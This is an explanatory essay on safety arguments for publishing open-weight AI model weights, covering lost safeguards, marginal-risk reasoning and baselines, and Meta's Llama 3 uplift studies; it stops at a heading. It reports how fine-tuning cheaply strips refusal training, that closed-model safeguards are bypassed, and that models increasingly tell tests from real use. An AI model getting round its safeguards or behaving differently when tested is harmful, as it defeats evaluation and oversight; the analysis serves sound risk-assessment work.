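# Safety arguments for releasing open-weight AI models whose dangerous capabilities cannot be ruled out

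## What a safety argument loses when the weights are public

A computer stores a large AI model as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights, often billions of them, until the model's outputs fit the training data. For the leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who has the finished file can run the model without repeating the training.

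An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A closed model stays on servers controlled by the developer or a licensed host, and users send it requests through a chat page or a programming interface. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that runs from models nobody outside the company can use to models published with their weights, data and code. Only models at the fully open end are properly called "open source". Meta's Llama models, for instance, don't qualify because they have a restrictive licence and come without their training code. Licences also do little to control use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

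Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of new examples, which shifts its behavior or improves it in a narrow field at a small fraction of the original cost. People use it to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. These uses are much of the case for open release, along with the freedom to study a model closely and to keep sensitive data on one's own machine. But fine-tuning can also make a model stop refusing harmful requests. The best open-weight models are strong, less than a year behind the best closed ones according to Bengio and colleagues.

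### The two usual supports

A developer that releases a powerful model usually bases its safety argument on one of two claims. The first is that the model cannot give serious help with the harm in question, however a user asks (inability). The second is that refusals, filters and account monitoring keep any help the model might be able to give from people who would misuse it (safeguards).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, marks the point where the weight of the argument shifts from inability to safeguards. OpenAI calls that point High capability. A model reaches it when its capabilities would significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI sets the bar for severe harm high: thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The threshold has a more exact form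 in each field:

- In biology and chemistry, a High model gives "novices" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. The comparison is with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.
- In cybersecurity, a High model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

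Below the High capability level, the safety argument rests on what the model cannot do. At High, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. At a further level, Critical, which covers qualitatively new routes to harm, it requires safeguards even during development. When OpenAI wrote this version of its framework, in April 2025, it said that its models' limited capabilities had so far been enough to support the argument and that it expected to need safeguards soon.

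For a closed model this is a workable arrangement, because safeguards stand ready when inability fails. Publication of the weights removes most of them.

### What the developer gives up

The first safeguard a safety argument loses is filtering. A hosted model usually sits behind separate programs that scan the user's request and the model's answer and block what looks harmful. A developer can publish these filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user who runs the model at home can trivially switch them off.

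When the weights are public, a safety argument also loses monitoring and account bans. The host of a closed model can ask customers who they are, watch for suspicious use and shut people out. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic revealed in 2026 that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If those users had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer could not have inspected their requests or closed their accounts.

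The developer also loses the ability to withdraw a flawed model. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. Users came to download that model over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. Hugging Face can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone else has stored or uploaded again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because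 a release in one country spreads to all of them and no country can reverse it.

A developer can delay the loss by hosting the model first and publishing the weights later, but this gives no protection once the weights are public. Casper and colleagues list staged deployment of this kind among the methods that need more research, because it lets a developer observe unexpected uses while plans can still change.

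Closed models are not secure either. Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service. But a developer running such a service can detect the attack and revoke access, which it can no longer do once the weights are public.

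### Refusals and gaps in knowledge

Two protections are built into the weights, so every copy has them. One is trained refusal. Before release, developers fine-tune a model to decline harmful requests, and a downloaded copy will also decline them until someone trains it to stop.

Removing the safety training from a model with public weights can cost very little. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen and colleagues did this to Meta's Llama 2-Chat models with a single graphics processor and a budget under $200. The largest model afterwards refused only about 1% of the harmful instructions in two test sets. It also kept its performance on two general benchmarks, which is the more worrying result because an attacker has little use for a compliant model that no longer works well. A year later, the price was much lower. The experiments in *Badllama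 3* (2024) removed the refusals from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in five minutes for under $0.50, and from the 70-billion-parameter version in 45 minutes for under $2.50. The smaller model took half an hour on a free online service.

These figures date from 2023 and 2024, and larger models have appeared since, so they may not reflect current prices. But most users don't need to pay anything, because one person can do the work and share the result. *Badllama 3* reports that the file others would add to their own copies is under 100 megabytes. CBS News counted more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the search term for models with their refusals removed. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark of terrorist misuse in which such models had almost no guardrails left.

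Toh and Jain conclude that a safety evaluation of the published model provides little evidence about the copies that others derive from it. This is true of any test that the model passed by refusing. It is too strong for tests of ability run with refusals already switched off, because removing refusals exposes a model's abilities without adding to them. Further training on specialist material or a connection to outside tools can add abilities, so the conclusion still applies to copies modified in those ways.

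The other protection that survives publication is a model's lack of dangerous knowledge. If a model never learned how to carry out a dangerous procedure, an attacker who removes its refusals still has to supply the missing knowledge through further training. Casper and colleagues note that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training on trillions of words or word fragments, and that developers find it hard to remove knowledge afterwards. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data therefore gives protection that is harder to undo than refusals. But they write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so the realistic aim is to make the work onerous.

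### Why tests no longer exclude danger

Safeguards on an open-weight model are absent or easy to remove, so the safety argument has to rest on the model's inability to cause serious harm. For weak models, a short test was enough to show this. A model that could not answer a student's questions about virology could not guide anyone through making a weapon.

This argument no longer works for stronger models, partly because of the limits of the tests. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a pathogen with a chatbot's help and count the successes. Bengio and colleagues explain that coming close to doing so, or publishing the results, might violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. So researchers use harmless substitutes, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, synthesizing a pharmaceutical, or answering written questions about laboratory protocols. A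 low score is informative because a model that cannot troubleshoot a harmless procedure probably cannot troubleshoot a dangerous one. A high score is much less informative, because it removes the reason for confidence without proving danger. An attacker must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult work by hand.

The resulting evidence can conflict, even between tests of what sounds like the same skill, as it did for OpenAI's 2025 model o3. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, noted in a review for OpenAI that o3 had scored above the expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory protocols. The model also fell short of experts on TroubleshootingBench, a newer benchmark. Yet in a separate study that Bengio and colleagues report, o3 outperformed 94% of domain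 experts at troubleshooting virology protocols.

METR described o3 as close to OpenAI's High threshold, but an outsider cannot work out how close. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed, and OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. OpenAI later added that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry internally in advance, but it did not share them.

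In July 2025 OpenAI stopped relying on the argument that a model lacks dangerous capabilities for one of its products, ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. It also describes the test results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further fine-tuning or longer runs might bring out abilities that the evaluators had missed.

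The decision soon looked ordinary, because developers could usually no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in their leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* records the same treatment for gpt-5-thinking. Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed the capability threshold. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early warning in its own tests.

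Studies with human participants might settle the matter but have not yet done so. Bengio and colleagues cite one in which a model without safeguards helped people substantially more than the internet alone did on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found small effects or none, and the results were mostly not statistically significant, but these studies had few participants and used models that were soon out of date. Testing before release has also become less reliable in general because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

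OpenAI resolved the doubt about ChatGPT agent fairly easily, by activating the safeguards that its framework prescribes for High models, and released the product. A developer with identical test results that plans to publish the weights cannot do the same, because most of those safeguards would stop working once someone downloaded the model. It can either withhold the weights or argue for release on other grounds.

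### What an open release can still rest on

Four supports remain, and developers often use more than one of them.

A developer that compares its model with alternatives estimates how much danger the release would add to what attackers can already get from web search, existing open-weight models or closed models, rather than how dangerous the model is overall. The estimate depends heavily on which alternative the developer picks. OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and a model that clearly exceeds those tools may add very little to what attackers can do with the open-weight models of 2026.

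Worst-case testing extends the inability argument to the claim that a model lacks dangerous capabilities even after an attacker has modified it. To test this before release, the developer fine-tunes its own model to be as capable and compliant as possible in a dangerous field and measures the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Removal of knowledge is an attempt to make inability true in the first place, chiefly by keeping dangerous material out of the training data.

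People who argue for a release because it benefits defenders can concede that it will also help some attackers. They weigh that help against the benefit to those who find and fix weaknesses. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued similarly in a July 2026 letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They said that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable strength.

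## Marginal risk: what the comparison claims and where it can fail

A developer that can no longer show that its model is harmless may still argue that publishing it would change very little. The argument depends on marginal risk, the difference a release makes to the harm people can expect:

*marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it*

Marginal risk is the expected harm if a developer releases a model's weights minus the expected harm if it withholds them. Expected harm is the sum, over all possible harms, of each harm's size multiplied by its probability. The expected harm with release is the absolute risk. After a release, nobody can observe the expected harm without it, because that world didn't happen. That quantity includes the harm attackers would have done by other means.

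Marginal risk can be much smaller than absolute risk. Suppose that people attempt some kind of attack 200 times a year and 1.0% of attempts succeed, which gives 2.0 successful attacks. If a new open-weight model raises the success rate to 1.2%, the expected number of successful attacks rises to 2.4. The marginal risk is then 0.4 attacks a year, one-sixth of the absolute risk of 2.4.

A developer could describe this change as an increase of 0.2 percentage points, a 20% increase or 0.4 more expected attacks a year. If each attack killed 1,000 people, the increase would be 400 expected deaths a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase as an amount of harm rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

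Marginal risk is useful to consider because a company that withholds its model protects nobody from attackers who already have an equally useful one. It is also easier to measure than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, so there is little evidence for estimating absolute risk, but a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

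But a developer that wants to express marginal risk as harm still needs to estimate the starting level. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgment, and then estimates what the models add. In the example above, a developer could not calculate the 0.4 attacks just from knowing that its model scored slightly higher than another on a test. It would also need the 200 attempts and the 1.0%.

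### Six steps and their adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out how to apply the idea to open weights. They ask how far open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. A complete analysis of any one kind of misuse has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would carry out the misuse.
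2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, meaning what open models add to the existing risk once existing defenses have done their work.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the new risk, by adapting old defenses or building new ones.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

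Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies against these steps, covering misuses from phishing emails to biological weapons and child sexual abuse material. They found six of the seven incomplete. In their view, these studies do not show on their own that open models increase the risk to society, though being incomplete doesn't make them wrong.

That result is a lack of evidence that the marginal risk is large, and supporters of open release can easily mistake it for evidence that the risk is small. A developer that relies on the marginal risk being low has to complete the same six steps as a critic who claims it is high.

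The method can find that marginal risk is low or considerable, as two cases in the same paper show. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had free tools for this, defenders could use the same tools with better access to their own systems, and they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with open models. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but people could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person, non-experts could use the results, many of the models ran on an iPhone, and there were already victims.

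The cybersecurity conclusion dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that the balance between attack and defense will not change dramatically as models improve. It therefore cannot support releasing a much stronger model unless someone rechecks that assumption.

Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not account for the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding, and it covers only known dangers.

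Governments and industry took up marginal risk quickly. In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report that assesses the marginal risks of open weights by comparing them with the risks of other existing technologies, including closed models and small models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (individual weights). NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government not to restrict open weights for now, more because evidence was lacking than because the risk had been found to be low. According to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency wrote that even with perfect forecasts of model performance, quantifying marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult". NTIA could not yet measure marginal risk, and it recommended gathering evidence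 first.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a broad consensus for judging the risks of an open release by how much it adds to the risks from existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, keeps the concept but warns that small increases can add up over successive releases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, considers safety frameworks especially valuable when a model creates "heightened marginal risk" rather than being one more tool about as effective as existing ones.

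### What has to be true

A developer preparing a release has test scores for its model, not counts of attacks. It finds that an existing model scores about as well and concludes that the release would add little risk. This follows only if the existing model is a real substitute, attackers can use it, equal scores mean equal danger, and other conditions stay the same.

An existing resource is a substitute for an open model only if it helps with whatever is stopping the attacker. Kapoor and colleagues mention language models that give accurate information about pandemic pathogens. The same information is on the internet, so a model that only repeats it adds little. But a web page that lists the steps of a laboratory procedure is no substitute for a model that can work out why the procedure failed. Similarly, Photoshop was a poor substitute for open image models because only skilled users could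 make the same kind of picture with it.

Closed models are harder to count as substitutes because their safeguards stop some attackers. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that these safeguards work well, and the high success rate of attacks on them supports the warning. For OpenAI's gpt-oss release, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the closed model o3 without refusals to represent the most that an attacker could get from o3, whether by tricking it or by splitting a dangerous question into harmless parts. This is a reasonable upper bound, but it overestimates what attackers already have, because people using the public o3 still had to get past its safeguards. A developer that uses it as an estimate will therefore underestimate what its own release adds.

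Even a perfect substitute makes no difference if attackers don't know about it or can't run it. Williams and colleagues examine this problem for developers that lower their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. Publishing the weights is an extreme form of this. They note that an attacker may not know which model would help most and may use the best-known one. A release by a famous company could then increase the danger even if an obscure model was already just as capable. They also doubt that switching is always easy, particularly from a closed model to an open one, which the attacker may have to install and run.

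Marginal risk also depends on the hardware a model needs. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which limits direct misuse mostly to well-resourced groups. So a small model that runs on a single machine might add risk even if a much larger one with better scores is already public. Attackers who find a copy of the larger model with its safeguards already removed can skip the fine-tuning, but they still need the hardware to run it.

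Equal scores are also weak evidence of equal danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss's ranking against other models varied with the test, that most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and that models may differ in ways no score captured, such as how often they make things up or how easy they are to fine-tune. They also fine-tuned only gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, not the rivals they compared it with. This understates what the rivals could do and so overstates how much danger gpt-oss adds. The error is on the cautious side, but it makes the comparison less exact.

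Two models with the same score can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose an attack has two steps, again with invented numbers. One model gets an attacker through the first step 80% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Another model does the reverse. Both have the same average score, and an attacker with either one succeeds 8% of the time. An attacker with both can use the better model for each step and succeed 64% of the time. A developer that looked only at average scores would conclude that the second model added nothing. Williams and colleagues think that using two risky models together would probably give an attacker some extra benefit.

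Finally, the comparison assumes that nothing else changes, but a release can also change how many people attempt attacks. If the model in the first example also attracted 50 new attackers, there would be 250 attempts at a success rate of 1.2%, or 3.0 successful attacks. The marginal risk would then be 1.0 successful attacks a year instead of 0.4. No test of the model can measure this increase in attempts. Williams and colleagues expect accidents, such as a model giving harmful medical advice, to increase with the number of users even if every model on the market is equally flawed.

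The new model can also reduce harm by helping defenders. If only 0.9% of the original 200 attempts succeeded as a result, the expected number of successful attacks would fall to 1.8 and the marginal risk would be negative. This is why Kapoor and colleagues include defenses in two of their six steps. A claim about marginal risk is therefore a forecast of how attackers, defenders and other developers will respond, and test scores are only part of the evidence for it.

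### The choice of baseline

The baseline, the alternative to which the developer compares its release, can matter more than any test result. The table continues the invented example and changes only the assumed baseline. In every case, 200 attempts with the new model have a success rate of 1.2%.

| What attackers would otherwise use | Success rate without the release | Extra attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
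| Web search only | 0.4% | 1.6 |
| Existing open-weight models | 1.0% | 0.4 |
| Closed models, after getting past their safeguards | 1.1% | 0.2 |
| A rival's expected open release | 1.2% | 0 |

The expected total is 2.4 attacks in every row. A developer could report a fourfold difference between the first two rows, or no added risk, without changing any test results.

Studies of biological and cyber risk often compare a model with web search, as Meta did for Llama. In 2026 that comparison no longer shows what one more release would add, because without it attackers would still have the open models that others have published. The 1.6 attacks are the combined effect of this model and the earlier ones. That figure is useful to a government that wants to know how AI has changed the risk, but it overstates what one company would change by withholding its model.

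Existing open-weight models are a more dependable baseline for marginal risk than closed models, because attackers will still have them whether or not the developer releases its own. If the developer of a closed model improved its safeguards a month after an open release, attackers would lose that alternative and keep the open model. The marginal risk of the release would then rise, after the developer who released it had already made the decision.

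Using a rival's expected release as the baseline gives the lowest estimate of marginal risk, but this baseline has the least evidence behind it. The developer must predict whether and when the rival will release its model, and how capable that model will be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* leaves open whether risk estimates should account for expected systems at all.

Developers can also choose other baselines. Williams and colleagues list human performance, the technology of an earlier year and the developer's previous model. Tse and colleagues, in a framework from the Chinese AI company Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, compare open releases with the best closed models. They ask for the most intensive evaluation when a release exceeds those models and much lighter checks when it falls well below them.

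*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines, and warns that if the baselines also shift over time, total risk can grow undetected. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies in 2025 and found that they did not consistently state which baseline they used. If a developer reports a small marginal risk without naming the baseline, a reader cannot tell which row of the table the number belongs to.

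### How small steps add up

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some test and the best open-weight model scores 45. A developer releases a model that scores 48 and calls the 3-point difference insignificant. The next developer compares its model, which scores 51, with that one and releases it too. If this continues, the fifth release scores 60. Each developer told the truth about its own release, but together the five releases made open-weight models dangerous.

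Noise in the tests makes this harder to notice. Wallace and colleagues report that some of their results are uncertain by several percentage points. If the uncertainty were 4 points, each careful developer in turn would have to say that its model was statistically indistinguishable from the previous one. The trend would be obvious only from comparing the fifth model with the one before the first.

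In OpenAI's paper, Wallace and colleagues judge the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, but they write that developers of open-weight models should also consider absolute risk. Otherwise, they warn, a series of releases could push open models to High or Critical capability "even without any clear step change improvements". Besides the comparison, they cite the model's absolute capability level as a reason to think the risk is small.

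*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that comparing a new model with existing models can be valuable, but warns that this baseline could lead to exponential growth in the overall risk. It says that open-weight releases in particular cannot depend on a comparison with the previous open release, and calls the practice a "slippery slope".

*marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, adds that a developer can make any increase in risk look acceptable by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Three releases that each add 1 point attract less concern than one that adds 3, though they raise the risk by the same total. Small increases also add up across developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

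The problem is worse for open weights than for closed models. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight release, so it permanently raises the baseline against which the next developer compares its own release.

Marginal risks can still be added up correctly across releases. If five releases each add 0.4 expected attacks a year to a baseline of 2.0, the total doubles to 4.0. The comparison fails when evaluators treat each small increase as zero and then compare the next release with the new, higher level.

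### When every developer cites the others

A related problem can arise in a single round of releases. Suppose three developers have equally capable models, any one of which would raise the expected number of attacks from 2.0 to 2.4 a year. Each developer assumes that the other two will publish anyway and concludes that its own release adds no risk. All three then publish, and the expected number rises to 2.4 a year, when it would have stayed at 2.0 if they had all held back.

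Each developer predicts that its rivals will release their models, and the prediction is correct only because the rivals predict the same. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes this danger, in which each company "behaves recklessly in part because it reasons that its competitors will behave recklessly". The LessWrong essay calls this use of marginal risk anti-cooperative, because developers ought to agree that none of them will build a system with unacceptable risks. Such an agreement would be hard to reach, especially across borders. But a developer that publicly treats its rivals' releases as certain gives them a reason to treat its own release the same way.

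Several companies have put similar reasoning into their safety policies. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six of thirteen organizations with such policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little risk. Meta's February 2025 framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, that rule would exempt two equally dangerous models, because removing either one would leave the other able to enable the scenario.

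OpenAI set stricter conditions for lowering its safeguards in response to a competitor. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and it could work between two hosted models. It helps little with a decision to publish weights, because almost none of the developer's safeguards would last after release.

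Williams and colleagues find this use of competitors unusual outside AI. European transport safety rules require a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones, but it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also give a legal example in which a worker has been exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts still hold all the owners liable, because a strict test of what each one changed would let them all escape liability.

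### Limits on the total

The simplest way to address both problems is to set a ceiling on absolute risk, regardless of what other models can do. In the running example, a ceiling of 3.0 attacks a year would allow releases that brought the total to 2.4 and then 2.8. It would block a third release that brought the total to 3.2, even though each release added the same 0.4.

Setting such a ceiling requires an estimate of absolute risk, which developers turned to marginal risk to avoid. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes how, in practice, they mostly use limits on capability, such as OpenAI's High level, in place of limits on harm. A capability limit is easier to test against, and it catches the fifth model in the series above because that model scores 60 whatever the fourth one scored. Tse and colleagues want these limits to be lower for open-weight models than for closed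 ones, and reviewed periodically as capabilities accumulate. They also argue that the acceptable level depends on how much harm society can absorb, so better defenses could justify a higher limit.

A ceiling on total risk is hardest to defend when another developer's release has already pushed the total above it. Withholding a second, equally capable model would not bring the total back down, and it would deny people the model's benefits. This is a strong argument for judging releases by marginal risk. But the ceiling still prevents further increases, and a developer that wants an exception must at least admit that total risk is already too high.

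Another reply is to assume that a rival will soon publish a similar model and count only the harm the release adds before then. If the release adds 0.4 attacks a year and the rival's model would arrive in three months, the release is responsible for 0.1 attacks. Reporting that figure is more honest than rounding it to zero, and some of the evidence for it is measurable. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* reports that NTIA recommends tracking how long open models take to match the capabilities of leading closed ones. The 2026 international report put that lag at under a year.

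A short lag shows that open models have caught up quickly in the past, but not that a particular rival will publish regardless of what other developers do. If the rival is waiting to see what this developer decides, the calculation is circular again. Small speedups can also add up. If each of five releases built on the one before and came three months earlier than it otherwise would have, the dangerous model could arrive 15 months early.

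The third reply is to fix the baseline at a date. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. OpenAI's definition of High capability in biology uses a fixed date, 2021. In the series of five releases, a developer that compared each release with the model from before the series would report increases of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 points. Rivals' releases would no longer raise the baseline, and by the second or third release the increase would be too large to dismiss as noise.

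A fixed baseline can overstate how much a new release adds to risk. Once a dangerous open model is public, every later model of the same strength will show a large increase in risk over a 2021 or 2023 baseline, even if withholding it would protect almost nobody. A developer needs the fixed baseline to see how close open models have come to the danger level, and a current one to see how much its own release would change.

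If the fixed comparison shows an unacceptable total and the current one shows a negligible addition, neither result is enough to decide what the developer should do. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers prepare to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The developer of a closed model can do part of this late, by strengthening the safeguards on a model already in use. The developer of an open-weight model has to act before the release that would make the total unacceptable.

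## Llama: comparison with a web search

Meta was the first to use a baseline on a large scale to justify publishing a leading model's weights. In July 2024, for Llama 3, it compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet. Over the next two years it moved to other baselines as its own and other developers' models improved.

Meta had been under pressure to explain its risk assessments since a leak in 2023. That February it gave the first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have expected the leak, and asked how it had assessed the risks before the release. They also objected that Llama complied with requests that ChatGPT refused, such as writing a message in which a scammer poses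 as someone's son and asks for money.

In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its licence. Its safety argument relied mainly on refusal training and on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, and Meta described their findings on help with weapons as marginal. It reported no comparison between Llama 2 and other resources an attacker could use.

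### Llama 3 against the internet

Meta made this comparison for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. It defined uplift as the additional risk a new technology poses compared with existing ones, such as web search, and ran two studies with human participants to measure it.

In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious attack, covering the agent's acquisition, production, weaponization and delivery. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, which Meta had connected to web search, code execution tools and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored each plan on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success. To limit individual bias, they used a Delphi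 process, in which experts see one another's assessments and can revise their own.

Teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly better. This held for all teams combined and separately for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions and for chemical and biological scenarios. Meta concluded that there was a low risk that releasing the models would increase the danger of such attacks.

The cyberattack study had 62 volunteers from inside Meta, 31 with experience of offensive security (breaking into computer systems) and 31 novices. Everyone first attempted a simulated attack with the internet but no language model, then a different attack of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama. Meta compared how many phases of the attack they completed in each round and found no significant improvement among novices or experts. Because everyone worked without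 Llama first, practice could have made it look more useful than it was. If the second attack was slightly harder, that could have hidden real help from the model.

Meta also tested whether the models could attack a vulnerable machine on their own. The models were good at finding network services and open ports, but neither version broke in across 20 runs with the 70-billion-parameter model and 23 with the 405-billion-parameter model.

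Web search is a demanding baseline for a developer that wants to show low risk. If a model adds nothing to what people can do with a search engine, it probably adds little for people who also have other AI models. A convincing null result would therefore have supported a claim of low marginal risk. It would also have come close to an inability argument, because it would have shown that the model gives no serious help beyond public information. Meta's result is less convincing the larger the effect its studies could have missed.

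### What a null result can exclude

A study's statistical power is the probability that it finds a significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two separate groups and a task that each person either completes or doesn't, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

where p₁ is the true success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The factor 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The rates below are invented.

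| True success rate without and with the model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 52% | 31 |
| 20% and 40% | 79 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
| 1.0% and 1.2% | about 43,000 |

Meta's study had 31 novices. A study with that many people in each of two groups could reliably detect a model that raised the success rate from 20% to 52%. If the model doubled the rate to 40%, the study would have only about a 40% chance of a statistically significant result. Even if exactly 20% of each group succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −20 to +20 percentage points, which would rule out a dramatic improvement but barely rule out a doubling.

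Meta's cyber study probably did better than this, because comparing people with themselves removes some of the noise. How much it removes depends on how consistently each person performs. But the earlier example of marginal risk involved a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, which meant 0.4 extra attacks a year. The last row of the table shows that measuring a rise that small would take 86,000 volunteers, more than any developer could recruit.

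The chemical and biological study is harder to judge. Meta wrote that a preliminary study and a power analysis had ensured a sufficient sample, but its account gives neither the number of teams nor the size of effect the sample could detect. Both matter because smaller effects require larger samples. Working in pairs also halves the number of results, so 60 participants would produce 30 plans, 15 in each condition. With that many plans, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in average scores of about one standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller.

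The automated attacks raise the same problem in a simpler form. A model that broke in on 5% of its attempts would still have a 31% chance of failing 23 times in a row. Someone running the model at home can make thousands of attempts, so a success rate of 5% could be dangerous even though it would be poor for a human attacker.

Critics also objected that Meta had tested the wrong version of the model. Meta's account of the two human studies doesn't mention removing the model's refusals or training it further on weapons or hacking, though attackers could do both. *Badllama 3* had shown that removing Llama 3's refusals took minutes. If the model refused some of the volunteers' requests, the studies measured how much it helped people who could not get around refusals. Larger groups would have reduced the statistical uncertainty but would not have fixed this problem.

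The Llama 3 studies are therefore reasonable evidence that the unmodified 2024 models did not give a very large advantage in planning an attack or breaking into a simulated network. They provide little evidence about moderate advantages or laboratory work, and they cannot support releasing a stronger model two years later.

### When a model "uniquely" enables a threat

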